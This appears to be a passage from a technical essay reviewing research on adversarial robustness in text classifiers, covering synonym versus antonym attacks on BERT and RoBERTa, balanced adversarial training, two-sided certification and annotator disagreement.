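Image classifiers that Tramèr and colleagues trained against large pixel changes often kept their answers even when the changes made people see a different digit. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) investigated whether a text model that learns to ignore synonyms similarly ignores antonyms. They call excessive sensitivity "fickleness" and excessive invariance "obstinacy".

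An ordinary model can make both mistakes on the same phrase. In *CLINE*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2021) gave BERT the phrase "creepy but ultimately unsatisfying thriller", which it correctly labelled negative. When they replaced "ultimately" with "lastly", BERT changed its label to positive. When they instead replaced "unsatisfying" with "satisfying", BERT still labelled the phrase negative. Robust training is meant to correct the first mistake, but it could make the second more common.

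### A synonym attack and an antonym attack

Chen and colleagues used two tasks in which the input is a pair of sentences. In MNLI, as in SNLI, the model decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, but MNLI covers several genres of writing. In Quora Question Pairs, the model decides whether two questions are duplicates.

They trained BERT and RoBERTa, a model of the same type with a different pretraining procedure, in three ways. The first was ordinary training. The second was the training step from SAFER, Ye and colleagues' smoothing method. This step replaces words with random synonyms each time a sentence comes up in training, without changing the label. The third was A2T, a more traditional kind of adversarial training, which trains the model on rewordings chosen to make it err.

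Then they attacked each model in two ways. The synonym attack replaces words with synonyms, starting with those that influence the model most, until the model's answer changes. The antonym attack replaces one word with an antonym from WordNet and succeeds if the model's answer stays the same. This attack makes sense only where an antonym is likely to change the true label, so Chen and colleagues left out the "neither" pairs in MNLI and the non-duplicates in the Quora data.

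In one MNLI pair, the first sentence says that employers are still driving, and the second that employers have continued to operate motor vehicles. BERT predicted with 99.3% confidence that the second follows from the first. After the attack replaced "employers" with "employee" in the second sentence, that sentence no longer followed, but BERT's confidence rose to 99.5%. In a Quora pair about the difference between analog and digital systems, the attack changed "difference" to "sameness" in one question. BERT still classified the questions as duplicates, and its confidence rose from 92.2% to 97.6%.

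The table shows how often each attack succeeded:

| Task and model | Attack | Ordinary training | SAFER training | A2T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, BERT | Synonyms | 36.6% | 10.6% | 21.7% |
| | Antonym | 57.5% | 63.3% | 56.5% |
| MNLI, RoBERTa | Synonyms | 30.9% | 10.0% | 19.8% |
| | Antonym | 55.9% | 67.2% | 56.8% |
| Quora, BERT | Synonyms | 21.2% | 4.8% | 14.7% |
| | Antonym | 44.9% | 50.1% | 36.3% |
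| Quora, RoBERTa | Synonyms | 18.9% | 4.9% | 13.0% |
| | Antonym | 40.5% | 46.1% | 42.4% |

SAFER training cut the synonym attack's success rate by more than two thirds in all four cases and raised the antonym attack's by 5 to 11 percentage points. Two further tests with BERT showed the same pattern, with the antonym attack's success rate rising from 69.9% to 72.1% on SNLI and from 67.8% to 77.2% on MRPC, another collection of possible paraphrases.

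The change barely shows in ordinary test scores. BERT's accuracy on unaltered MNLI pairs fell from 84.0% to 83.8%, and on the Quora pairs it stayed at about 90.8%. RoBERTa's accuracy on MNLI fell by about 1.5 points.

The training probably caused the rise, because when Chen and colleagues used smaller batches of examples, the synonym attack succeeded less often and the antonym attack succeeded more often. They suspect that small batches make the model fit the synonym examples too closely. On MNLI, the rise was also several times larger than the variation between three repeated runs.

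A2T doesn't show the same increase in vulnerability to antonyms. It barely changed the antonym figure on MNLI, and with BERT on the Quora data it lowered both figures. Chen and colleagues write that both methods leave models more vulnerable to antonyms, but their own results for BERT contradict this. A2T also protected less against synonyms, so weaker training might be why it didn't raise vulnerability to antonyms as much. Weaker training wouldn't explain the drop from 44.9% to 36.3%, but the A2T figures include no measure of variation between runs.

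### Did the antonyms change the label?

The antonym attack counts as a success whenever the model keeps its answer, even though that answer is sometimes still correct. Chen and colleagues give the example "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun", paired with "we should have some outdoor activities". If "great" becomes "bad", the second sentence still follows from "we should go out and have fun". They chose tasks in which antonyms should usually change the label, but they don't report having human readers check the examples.

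This matters for the comparison as well as the absolute figures. A model with SAFER training may have become better at keeping its answer where the label really is unchanged, and the attack would count this improvement as extra failures. The search may add to the problem, because if it can try another word whenever the answer changes, it will tend to end on words that don't affect the label.

The doubt is greater for contradictions than for entailments. One sentence entails a second only if it supports everything the second says, so replacing almost any word in the second with its antonym is likely to break the relation. But two sentences contradict each other if they conflict on even one point, so an antonym elsewhere may not matter. For example, "A tall man is running" still contradicts "The man is asleep" if "tall" becomes "short". The MNLI test includes contradictions, but the Quora test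 includes only duplicates, and changing one question to its opposite will usually make the pair "not duplicates". The antonym figures rose by more than 5 points on Quora too, so swaps that leave the correct label unchanged are unlikely to explain the whole effect.

When Chen and colleagues instead added or removed a negation, as in changing "I can do it" to "I can't do it", they found a trade-off on the Quora data but no significant one on MNLI. So SAFER training doesn't make a model less responsive to every change of meaning.

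The source of the synonyms could also matter. Chen and colleagues say they followed the method of Ye and colleagues and built their lists from nearest neighbours among GloVe vectors, a standard set of word vectors. Ye and colleagues first adjusted these vectors to move antonyms apart. Chen and colleagues probably did the same, but don't mention it. If they skipped this step, words like "good" and "bad" could appear in each other's lists, and the training would directly teach the model to ignore the swaps that the antonym attack later makes.

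Wang and colleagues avoid the problem of unchecked labels, because their test uses examples that people edited by hand so that the correct label changed. They had also reported the trade-off a year before Chen and colleagues, who describe their own study as the first on it in language processing. Their robust training method, FreeLB, adds small changes to the word vectors instead of swapping words. They compared models on the human edits and on rewordings from the synonym attack TextFooler:

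| Task and model | Training | Correct on synonym rewordings | Correct on human edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, BERT | Ordinary | 88.7% | 89.8% |
| | FreeLB | 91.9% | 87.7% |
| SNLI, BERT | Ordinary | 48.6% | 73.0% |
| | FreeLB | 56.1% | 71.4% |
| IMDB, RoBERTa | Ordinary | 93.9% | 93.0% |
| | FreeLB | 95.2% | 92.6% |
| SNLI, RoBERTa | Ordinary | 55.1% | 75.2% |
| | FreeLB | 58.1% | 74.6% |

One of the edited reviews praises the Muppets as a childhood favourite but says this film makes the writer dizzy and isn't worth an adult's time. Ordinary BERT correctly classified it as negative, but BERT trained with FreeLB classified it as positive. Wang and colleagues suggest that FreeLB may have taught BERT to treat a few negative phrases among many positive ones as noise.

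The scores drop in all four comparisons, but only slightly, especially for RoBERTa. For the ordinary models, Wang and colleagues tried five learning rates and kept the best results on the edited texts. If they didn't do the same for the FreeLB models, that could explain part of the difference. The comparison also doesn't include FreeLB's accuracy on unedited texts, so some of the drop might be a general loss of accuracy.

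The two studies provide reasonable evidence that robust training can increase excessive invariance, but robust training is not its main source. BERT with ordinary training already failed 57.5% of the antonym attacks on MNLI, and SAFER training raised that by 5.8 points. Even if human labels showed that half of the ordinary model's failures were correct answers, it would still have made real errors on more than a quarter of the attacks.

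### Would a certified model behave differently?

Chen and colleagues describe SAFER as certified robust training, but training a model this way doesn't give it a certificate. In Ye and colleagues' method, this training only prepares the underlying classifier. The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier and requires a separate check for each text. Chen and colleagues report attack success rates but no certified accuracy. Their synonym attack still succeeded about 10% of the time on MNLI, and it could not have succeeded on any text with a valid certificate for the same swaps.

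Smoothing could itself add excessive invariance. Ye and colleagues build the longer lists for their random swaps from words connected to the original by a chain of synonyms, ranked by similarity. Two words with opposite meanings may therefore share some entries. Suppose the lists for "open" and "closed" each have 100 words and share 70. If two sentences differ only in these words, at least 70% of their scrambled copies could have come from either one. The proportion of copies with any given label can therefore differ by at most 30 percentage points between the sentences. If 85% of the first sentence's copies get the label "follows", at least 55% of the second sentence's copies must get it too, so the majority vote can't change. If the lists share no words, smoothing places no such limit on the classifier.

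No one seems to have published an antonym test of networks trained with interval bounds. Jia and colleagues worked out bounds for attention layers, the main component of models like BERT, but Chen and colleagues chose SAFER because interval methods don't scale well to models of that size. One could still run Chen and colleagues' antonym attack on the smaller networks that Jia and colleagues certified.

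The closest experiment uses interval bounds to reduce a different form of excessive invariance. Welbl, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Verified Robustness under Text Deletion Interventions*, started from the observation that a model can become more confident when it has less to read. In a fifth of SNLI test examples, they could delete at least 78% of the words in the first sentence without reducing a network's confidence in its answer. They therefore required that

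P(ŷ | x') ≤ P(ŷ | x) for every x' made by deleting words from x,

where ŷ is the network's original answer and P is the probability it assigns to that answer. The requirement needs no new human labels, because it says only that removing evidence shouldn't make the network more certain. Welbl, Huang and colleagues call it conservative, though they note that deleting a word like "somewhat" could properly raise confidence.

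They used interval bounds to cover all possible deletions at once, in training and testing. With ordinary training, the model answered correctly and provably met the requirement on only 2.8% of SNLI examples. Interval training raised this to 18.4%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 77.2% to 75.5%. On MNLI, the share rose from 7.8% to 17.4%, but ordinary accuracy fell from 60.0% to 45.0%.

Some of the gain on SNLI came from making the network easier to verify. For first sentences of up to twelve words, Welbl, Huang and colleagues could check every deletion directly. The interval-trained network answered correctly and met the requirement on 20.7% of examples, and interval bounds could prove nearly all of these cases. A network trained on harmful deletions found by search did both on 31.9%, but interval bounds could prove only 5.1%. Comparing the networks by these proofs alone would therefore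 favor the interval-trained one, even though the other met the requirement more often.

A network can also satisfy the requirement without ever changing its answer. One that gives every text the same probabilities satisfies it on every input, because its confidence never rises. The experiment therefore shows that interval training can reduce one symptom of ignoring the input, but not how a network trained to ignore synonyms would react to an antonym.

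### Earlier signs of excessive invariance in text

Researchers saw language models ignore important changes before anyone linked the problem to synonym training. In *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, Niu and Bansal (2018) tested systems that answer technical questions about the Ubuntu operating system. They made some edits that should not change the reply and others that should, such as adding "not" or changing "install" to "uninstall".

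Niu and Bansal scored each reply by how well its technical verbs and nouns matched those of the original human reply. This score should fall when the question's meaning changes, since the original reply no longer fits. It didn't fall significantly for either of the two systems they tried. For one of them, the score for verbs was 5.94 out of 100 on the original questions and 6.06 after negation. They concluded that the systems were ignoring the changes. That may be too strong, because the scores were so low that the systems' replies rarely matched the human ones even on the original questions. By a separate measure of similarity, the systems' replies to the negated questions differed somewhat from their replies to the original ones.

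Niu and Bansal's other experiment gives clearer evidence. Two programs each held a private list and exchanged messages to find the one entry the lists shared. They succeeded 94% of the time with normal messages, and 95% of the time when Niu and Bansal replaced everything except the names of entries and their attributes with random words. The programs had evidently learned to pick out the names and ignore what was said about them.

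In *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020) studied models that answer questions about a passage. In one passage, the Spanish rename Fort Caroline "San Mateo". BERT answered "San Mateo" with 98% confidence when asked what Fort Caroline was renamed to after the Spanish attack. It gave the same answer with 99% confidence when "Fort Caroline" in the question was replaced with "Robert Oppenheimer".

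Their attack replaces names in the question with other names of the same kind, and it succeeds only if the model becomes more confident in its old answer. It worked on 54.7% of the questions BERT had tried to answer, although BERT had seen many unanswerable questions in training and could have replied that there was no answer. Of 100 successful attacks the researchers inspected, 84% had produced proper questions with a different answer or none. When the attack could replace words of any type, only 51% had. The rest had grammatical errors, made no sense or still had the original answer, so automatic edits often don't have their intended effect on the label.

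RoBERTa did better on the same test, with a rate of 34.5%. But on MNLI the antonym attack worked about as often against RoBERTa as against BERT, so a stronger model isn't reliably better at detecting changes like these. Both models are very small by current standards, and their failure rates don't show how often today's large language models make the same mistakes.

The problem extended beyond BERT and its relatives. In *Semantics Altering Modifications for Evaluating Comprehension in Machine Reading*, Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2021) tested twelve types of reading comprehension model, trained on four datasets, and found that the models consistently had trouble with passages whose meaning had changed.

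### Training on both kinds of change

The remedy that Chen and colleagues propose, Balanced Adversarial Training, shows the model both synonyms and antonyms. For each training text x, the program makes a synonym variant s and an antonym variant a. It then compares the lists of numbers by which the model represents these texts internally, using a distance d between 0 and 1. Besides the usual penalty for wrong answers, the model receives a penalty of

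max(0, d(x, s) + m − d(x, a)),

where m is the margin by which the antonym variant should be further away than the synonym variant. Chen and colleagues got the best results with m = 1. If the synonym variant is at distance 0.1 and the antonym variant at 0.3, the penalty is 0.1 + 1 − 0.3 = 0.8. It disappears only when the synonym variant is at distance 0 and the antonym variant at distance 1.

This "triplet" version lowered the antonym attack's success rate on MNLI to 34.3% for BERT and 33.0% for RoBERTa. A "pairwise" version, which sets the two distances separately, gave 35.5% and 38.7%. The synonym attack succeeded in 26% to 28% of cases, so the models kept only part of the robustness they had gained from SAFER training. On the Quora data, the triplet version lowered the antonym attack's success rate to 16.2% and 13.0%, while the synonym attack succeeded in 15.7% and 16.9% of cases. Accuracy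 on unaltered texts stayed within about half a point of ordinary training.

For BERT on MNLI, switching from SAFER training to the triplet version lowers the antonym attack's success rate by 29 points and raises the synonym attack's by 15. Whether this is an improvement depends on how often each kind of edit occurs and how much harm each error does.

The tests may overstate how well the balanced models respond to meaning, because both training and testing use antonyms from WordNet. A model could learn to react to particular word pairs without learning much about opposites in general. Negation would be a harder test, since it can reverse a sentence's meaning without using a WordNet antonym.

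The penalty also doesn't depend on whether the label has changed. In the weather example, training pushes "great" and "bad" apart although both versions have the same label. This needn't cause an error, because a classifier can give the same label to texts it represents very differently. But Chen and colleagues define both kinds of error by the label, while the method draws its boundary around M(x), as approximated by WordNet and word vectors.

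Wang and colleagues apply a similar idea before the task is known. They continue RoBERTa's general training on books and Wikipedia, using two kinds of variants of each text. The first kind replaces about 40% of the words with synonyms or closely related words, and the second replaces about 20% with antonyms or random words. The model learns to place the original closer to the first kind than to the second. The resulting model was more accurate than RoBERTa on human-edited texts from all four tasks they tried, by 1.6 points on average. It was also about half a point better on synonym rewordings. These gains are modest, but they show that a model can improve on one kind of error without getting worse on the other.

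Welbl, Minervini and colleagues found a similar benefit in reading comprehension. They randomly replaced names in questions and trained BERT to respond that the passage gives no answer. Their attack's success rate fell from 54.7% to 18.9%, and to 20.7% with names that BERT hadn't seen in this training. BERT also became better at ignoring misleading sentences added to a passage without changing the correct answer. On one such test, the share of its answers that matched exactly rose from 61.3% to 64.0%.

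Overall accuracy on ordinary questions hardly changed, because a gain on unanswerable questions offset a loss on answerable ones. BERT correctly recognised 80.7% of unanswerable questions, up from 76.0%, and gave exact answers to 66.1% of answerable ones, down from 70.1%.

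## Can a guarantee also require the answer to change?

Balanced Adversarial Training makes a model more likely to react when an antonym reverses a sentence, but it proves nothing about any particular text. A certificate could do that. Besides S(x), the changes that should leave the answer alone, someone would have to specify a second set, C(x), of changes that should alter it, and write down the correct new label t(x') for each text in C(x). A two-sided guarantee for x is then a proof that

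f(x') = y for all x' in S(x), and f(x') = t(x') for all x' in C(x).

For "The film is good", S(x) might contain "The film is great", and C(x) might contain "The film is not good" with the new label "negative". When the labels are twenty news topics, it can be easier to say that the answer must change than to specify the new one. A weaker version therefore requires only f(x') ≠ y on C(x).

A classifier that meets both requirements exists if and only if S(x) and C(x) have no text in common, because a shared text would need two different labels. For one classifier to meet the guarantees across a whole test set, no two guarantees can require different labels for the same text. Such conflicts can't arise if every required label is the true one, since the oracle then meets all the requirements.

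Certificates based on the number of edits violate this condition. If S(x) contains every text within one inserted word of "The film is good", it also contains "The film is not good". Anyone who wants to prove that the answer stays the same on S(x) and changes on C(x) must first remove the texts in C(x) from S(x). The resulting guarantee is the exact definition of robustness, applied only to texts whose labels someone has specified. A classifier that labels every review positive fails it if C(x) contains a negative review.

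### A proof small enough to do by hand

For example, a classifier might give each word a weight, add up the weights, and call a review positive if the total is above zero and negative otherwise. In this example, "good" has weight 2.0, "fine" 1.5, "great" 2.5 and "not" −4, and every other word has weight 0. For "The film is good", S(x) contains the three sentences that use "good", "fine" or "great", and C(x) contains the same sentences with "not" before the adjective.

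The adjective contributes between 1.5 and 2.5, so the total for every text in S(x) is above zero and the answer stays positive. With "not" added, the total lies between −2.5 and −1.5, so the answer is negative for every text in C(x), which completes the proof of both halves.

If "not" instead weighs −1, the proof of stability still holds, because no text in S(x) contains "not". But the totals for the negated sentences now lie between 0.5 and 1.5, so the proof of reversal fails, and the classifier provably labels "not good", "not fine" and "not great" positive. An ordinary certificate over S(x) is identical for the two classifiers, although only one of them changes its label when "not" is added to these sentences. The reversal proof works only if "not" weighs −2.5 or less.

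A particular kind of classifier may be unable to satisfy two sets even when they don't conflict. Suppose "bad" has a weight of −2 and readers take "The film is not bad" as mild praise. To classify that sentence correctly, "not" would need a weight above 2, but the other sentence requires −2.5 or less, so no weight works for both. A network that considers which words appear together doesn't have this limit.

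In a real network, inserting "not" also changes the length of the input. Abad Rocamora and colleagues point out that this is why interval bounds can't normally cover insertions and deletions. The reversal half doesn't need them to, since one can insert "not" first and then compute the bounds on the longer sentence with its own word lists. Each additional position for "not" requires one more run.

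### What verifiers can already express

The general theory of verification does not favour constant answers. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) defines the problem as showing that no input meeting a given condition produces an unsafe output. For stability, the condition describes S(x) and the unsafe output is any label other than y. For reversal, the condition describes the negated sentences and the unsafe output is "positive". *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) lists specifications such as finding the largest of several numbers or sorting them, both of which a network that always gave the same output would fail.

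*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) goes furthest in this direction. It deals with circuits, which are selected parts of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. One property requires the circuit to give the same decision as a reference program on every input in a declared domain, so the circuit's answer must change wherever the program's does. Another requires the same decision for inputs that differ only in ways declared irrelevant to the task. The first property implies the second if the program ignores those differences. But the program must give the oracle's answer on every input in the domain. People can write such a program to check whether brackets match, but not to judge film reviews.

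Recent certificates for text, such as the CluCERT method of Wang and colleagues, still guarantee only that the answer stays the same. *AdaptDel* (2025) adjusts the share of words it deletes during smoothing based on the text's length, which lets it certify larger sets of edited texts than CERT-ED, especially for long inputs. Neither method identifies edits that should change the label.

### Confidence that must not rise

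Welbl, Huang and colleagues require that a model's confidence not rise when words are deleted. This requirement falls between requiring the same answer and requiring a specified new one. In their example, a network judges whether "A boy dressed in blue holds a toy" follows from "A little boy in a blue shirt holding a toy". The network gave "follows" a probability of 86.4%, which rose to 91.9% after they deleted some words from the first sentence of the pair, "A little boy in a blue shirt holding a toy".

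If "toy" is deleted from the first sentence, the second no longer follows, so a two-sided guarantee would put this deletion in C(x) and require the answer "undecided". *Text-CRS* (2023) uses smoothing to certify the reverse, that the label stays the same when an attacker deletes fewer than a computed number of words. If such a certificate covered this pair and one deletion, it would prove that the model makes an error. Welbl, Huang and colleagues require neither outcome. They consider it contentious to say exactly how probabilities should respond to each deletion, since removing "the" hardly matters but removing "not" can matter a lot. They mention a stricter property, that confidence should keep falling as more words are deleted, but don't try to prove it.

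Their proof gets round the problem of changing lengths by using two facts about the network they study, which compares the sentences through attention.

For each word in the untouched sentence, the network takes a weighted average of the word vectors in the other sentence, with weights that add up to 1. After a deletion, it rescales the remaining weights to add up to 1 again. An average always stays within the range of the values it combines. If the first number in each of three word vectors is 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9, the first number in the average stays between 0.1 and 0.9 whichever words are deleted.

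The network also computes a list of positive numbers for each word in the shortened sentence and adds these lists up. Deleting words only removes positive terms, so if at least one word is deleted and at least one remains, the sum lies between the smallest term and the full sum minus that term. For terms of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8, the sum is between 0.2 and 1.3. Interval bounds carry both ranges through the remaining layers and give the highest probability that any deletion could produce for the original answer. If this doesn't exceed the probability on the full text, the network has the property for that pair.

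On 300 SNLI pairs, the proof took three seconds, while running the network alone took two. A search that kept the ten most promising deletions at each step took 505 seconds, and an exhaustive search, capped at 200,000 deletions per pair, took nearly 13 hours. For the interval-trained network, the search found violations in all but 19.3% of the SNLI test set, so the 18.4% that the proof covered is close to the true share without violations.

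That is still a low share for such a modest property, and extending the method to larger models would be hard. Welbl, Huang and colleagues expect the bounds to loosen in a model as deep as BERT. BERT also splits words into pieces, which makes it more complicated to delete whole words.

### Distances between sentences

The closest recent counterpart to a two-sided guarantee is "selective sensitivity", from *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*. It concerns the embedding of a text and not its label. A user lists some variants that keep the meaning of x and some that change it. Let R_inv be the largest distance from the embedding of x to that of a meaning-preserving variant, and R_sig the smallest distance to that of a meaning-changing one. The embedding passes if

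R_sig² − R_inv² > 0,

so that every listed change of meaning moves the text further than every listed rewording. This is the alignment condition of Tramèr and colleagues, cut down to a finite list and with meaning in place of the label.

The paper tests the condition on 209 short questions. GPT-5 wrote 25 rewordings and 15 meaning-changing edits for each, and three other language models checked them. The condition held for 29.7% of the questions with a commercial embedding model and 19.6% with an open one. A free paraphrase often moved a short question's embedding further than a negation, because the paraphrase replaced most of the words while the negation added one. The results also varied widely with the types of edit. With the commercial model, the condition held for 96.7% of questions when the rewordings changed only details such as punctuation and the other edits swapped names. It held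 for 45.0% when the rewordings were free paraphrases and the other edits changed a single attribute, such as a date.

On 64 paragraphs of around 110 tokens (words or pieces of words), the condition held for all 64 with the commercial model and for 63 with the open one. The median gap with the commercial model was 0.39, so in at least half the paragraphs even the nearest meaning-changing version had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 or less with the original (identical embeddings score 1). That is a large shift for one changed detail, so the edited versions may have differed from the originals in other ways too, which could have inflated the result.

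Even where the condition holds, it covers only the listed variants and doesn't determine what a classifier would do with the embeddings. It would also be too strict for sentiment classification, since it counts a swapped name as a change of meaning even if the verdict on the film stays the same.

### Linguistic rules and average performance

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021) argue in *The King is Naked* that robustness to word swaps captures too little of language, and propose robustness to linguistic rules instead. They use an oracle that, like that of Tramèr and colleagues, rejects unsuitable texts, such as a recipe for mushroom risotto submitted as a film review. A linguistic rule turns a text into a set of new texts, none of which the oracle rejects. Their "shallow negation" rule can turn "the movie was good" into "the movie was not good", "a bad film" or "it is false that the movie is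 good", but it excludes double negatives.

The rule has changed both the label and the meaning. It only requires that the text still express a judgement of a film. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska describe this as preserving the text's semantics with respect to the task, but it is a third notion of sameness, much looser than same meaning or same label. This looser notion lets one definition cover both synonyms, which should not change the answer, and negation, which should reverse it.

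A model is robust to the rule at a given text if

average of p' ≥ p − τ,

where p is the model's performance on the task, p' its performance on the texts the rule produces, and τ a small tolerance. Performance here means giving the right label, so the model has to follow the label when the rule changes it. But the condition concerns an average. If accuracy on the task is 90% and τ is 5 points, the model may get 15% of the negated texts wrong, and an attacker can pick from those. A certificate would exclude every such error.

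In their experiments, La Malfa and Kwiatkowska apply the rule by filling in templates with known labels, such as "This [category] movie is not very [negative word]", labelled positive. They trained four types of small networks on SST2, reaching about 90% accuracy. On the negation templates, the networks scored between 40% and 48%, worse than guessing. Adding collected examples of negation to the training data raised the two best types to 64% and 60% but hardly helped the others. BERT scored 79%, which would count as robust only with a tolerance of about 11 points.

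Some of the labels are doubtful. The templates would count "This thriller movie is not extremely boring" as positive, but many readers would call it lukewarm at best. Every filling of a template also has the same label, so the experiments measure accuracy on sentences with negation and don't compare the model's answers before and after a sentence is negated.

Training with interval bounds made little difference to how well the simplest networks handled negation. They scored 40% without it and 39% or 42% with it, depending on the size of the region around each word. Convolutional networks, which read short runs of neighbouring words, rose from 38% to 50% or 47%, about as good as guessing. On sentences that mix praise and criticism, the simplest networks fell from 47% to 29% or 28%. Stability within a small region around each word therefore didn't enable the networks to follow a reversal, and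 it sometimes came with worse performance on harder sentences.

### Where label-changing edits come from

Templates give short, artificial sentences. For real reviews, the most reliable method so far has been to pay people to rewrite them. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton asked crowd workers to revise 2,500 IMDB reviews so that the opposite label applied, while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. One worker changed a "worst" scene to a "wildest" one and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. The researchers read every rewrite and rejected about 2%. Each rewrite took around five minutes and cost 65 cents.

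An older type of network trained on the original reviews labelled 79.3% of the originals correctly, but only 55.7% of the rewrites. So in at least 23.6% of the pairs, it labelled the original correctly and the rewrite incorrectly. Because there were only two labels, this means it gave both reviews the same label when it should have changed its answer. After training on both kinds of review, it labelled 81.7% of the originals and 92.0% of the rewrites correctly.

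Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, would rather have a dataset's creators write the edits, since they know best what it is meant to test. A contrast set is a small group of texts close to a test example, usually with a different label. In a task about the order of events, changing "once she was picked" to "before she was picked" reverses the answer. Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets, with one person producing roughly 1,000 examples a week, and found that performance dropped by up to 25%. They also measure "contrast consistency", which a model achieves only if it labels every text in the set correctly.

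They stress that a contrast set can reveal that a model fails near an example but can't confirm that it succeeds, because nobody can label all the nearby texts. Certificates could fill part of this gap. A verifier can treat the edited review as another test text with its own human label and synonym lists, and prove that the model gives that label to every variant those synonyms allow. A two-sided score would count a review only if both versions have certificates. With certified accuracy of 74% on both the originals and the edited versions, that score could be anywhere from 48% to 74%.

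CheckList, a testing tool that Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020, needs less from the person who writes the edits because its "directional expectation" tests state only which way the output should move. For example, adding an insult to a tweet about an airline shouldn't make the predicted sentiment more positive. Such a test needs no new label for each text, like the deletion property of Welbl, Huang and colleagues. However, CheckList tries only a sample of edits and proves nothing about the rest.

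Language models can now write edits meant to change a text's label much more cheaply than people can, but these edits often fail to change it. In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had five language models rewrite texts with two methods and asked 90 people to label samples of 45 rewrites. For film review sentences, 42% to 73% of the rewrites had the opposite label, depending on the model and method. The share was 62% to 87% for news topics and 100% for SNLI.

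Filtering out the failures with another model doesn't solve the problem. Even the best judge models differed from people by an average of 22.78 percentage points in the share of rewrites they counted as successful. On film reviews, they mostly counted too many. (The paper describes the subtraction in the opposite order, but that would mean some judges counted more than 100% of rewrites as successful.) People didn't fully agree with one another either, with a kappa of 0.55 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

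A wrong entry in C(x) causes the same problem as a label-changing text in S(x), because the certificate then proves that the classifier makes a mistake. If someone had filled C(x) with these film rewrites without checking them, between 27% and 58% of the entries would have required the wrong answer.

### Does the list need the oracle again?

Describing every change that alters the label is as hard as describing every change that keeps it, and either description would already solve the task. Gardner and colleagues raise a practical version of this objection. They consider it very hard to write automatic rules for editing a text so that its label changes, because in most cases this requires a model that can already do the task.

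But C(x) doesn't have to contain every label-changing edit. A rule can apply to a narrow class of texts and leave all others alone. For example, if a review consists only of "The film is" and one of ten listed words of praise, inserting "not" before that word makes the review negative. Someone can know this without knowing how to label "The plot is thin but the acting is superb". They can also check every case, since the rule produces only ten sentences. Five choices for "film" would make fifty, which someone could still read in minutes.

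The same rule soon fails outside its class. "The film is not good, it is magnificent" is praise, and in a review of 200 words one negated adjective may not affect the verdict. A few rules also won't cover most of the ways to reverse a review. When two of Kaushik and colleagues' workers rewrote the same review, the places they changed overlapped by only 25.5% on average, and by 16.2% for the longest reviews. A classifier could be proven to handle negation and still ignore irony, a changed star rating or an added "supposedly".

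So the reply works. A two-sided guarantee built from narrow rules excludes the always-positive classifier and any other that ignores the listed changes, which no certificate over label-preserving changes to a positive review can do. But the guarantee doesn't cover how the classifier handles unlisted changes.

The objection also applies to the stability half. To claim that "great" can replace "good" without changing the label is to assume something about the oracle, just as it is to claim that "not" reverses the label. Someone who accepts lists of synonyms as label-preserving because of general knowledge about English has no principled reason to reject a list of negations.

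The two halves differ in whether meaning can stand in for the label. Where the label depends on meaning alone, a list of rewordings that preserve meaning can serve as S(x) for every task, but no list of meaning-changing edits can serve as C(x) for every task. For example, replacing Olivia Colman's name with Emma Thompson's changes the meaning of a review. The edit reverses the answer to whether the review praises Colman but leaves the sentiment the same. A supplier who doesn't know the task can therefore promise stability under rewording but can't say where the answer has to change.

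## What happens when there is no single correct label?

Both halves of a two-sided guarantee assume the oracle gives each text one true label. In practice, people supply the labels, and a dataset usually records the one most of them chose. If the minority was careless, the majority label is a good stand-in for O(x). But if people disagree because they read the text differently, there may be no true label for a certificate to preserve.

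### Do annotators disagree by accident?

In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) tested this on inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They took 100 sentence pairs from each of five datasets and had 50 people rate each pair on a slider from −50 (the second sentence is definitely false) to 50 (definitely true). After removing unreliable raters and pairs with too few usable ratings, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

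If people disagree only through carelessness, the ratings of a pair should cluster around one value. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski held back ten ratings per pair and fitted the rest with both a single bell curve and a mixture that could use several. Where the two fits differed, the mixture nearly always predicted the held-back ratings better. Most pairs had one cluster of opinion, but 20% had a second cluster with more than a fifth of the weight. For example, raters split over whether swatting something has to be forceful.

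In a smaller experiment, people disagreed more when they had more context. The variance of their ratings rose from 0.34 when they compared single words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 when they also read a whole paragraph. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski call this result exploratory, since longer texts also demand more attention.

In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) built the ChaosNLI dataset by collecting 100 labels for each of 4,645 examples. From SNLI and MNLI, they took only pairs on which just three of the original five annotators had agreed. New annotators had to pass a test, and the researchers blocked those who often mislabelled easy examples. The majority label among the 100 differed from the original majority label for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs.

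Some of these reversals show only that five labels are too few. Three of the original five annotators thought that a woman wearing headphones must be listening to music, but 93 of the new 100 called it undecided. For other pairs, annotators remain split even with more labels. When asked whether a person gliding with a huge parachute is "falling to safety", 50 people said that this follows and 50 said that it is undecided.

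Even with panels of 100 people, the majority label can differ from one panel to another. Nie and colleagues had a second panel of 100 label 200 SNLI pairs and 200 MNLI pairs. Its majority label matched the first panel's for 94% of the SNLI pairs and 86% of the MNLI pairs. Agreement would be higher on the full datasets, where most pairs are less disputed.

Language models now do much of this labelling, but they also have trouble with ambiguous texts. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models with a held-out human. In the studies with more reliable labels, average agreement was about 0.89 on clear texts and 0.66 on ambiguous ones. The models also disagreed more with one another on texts that divided people. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) finds that annotators also differ in how often they use each label, so some of the variation comes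 from the annotator rather than the text.

### A change of three points

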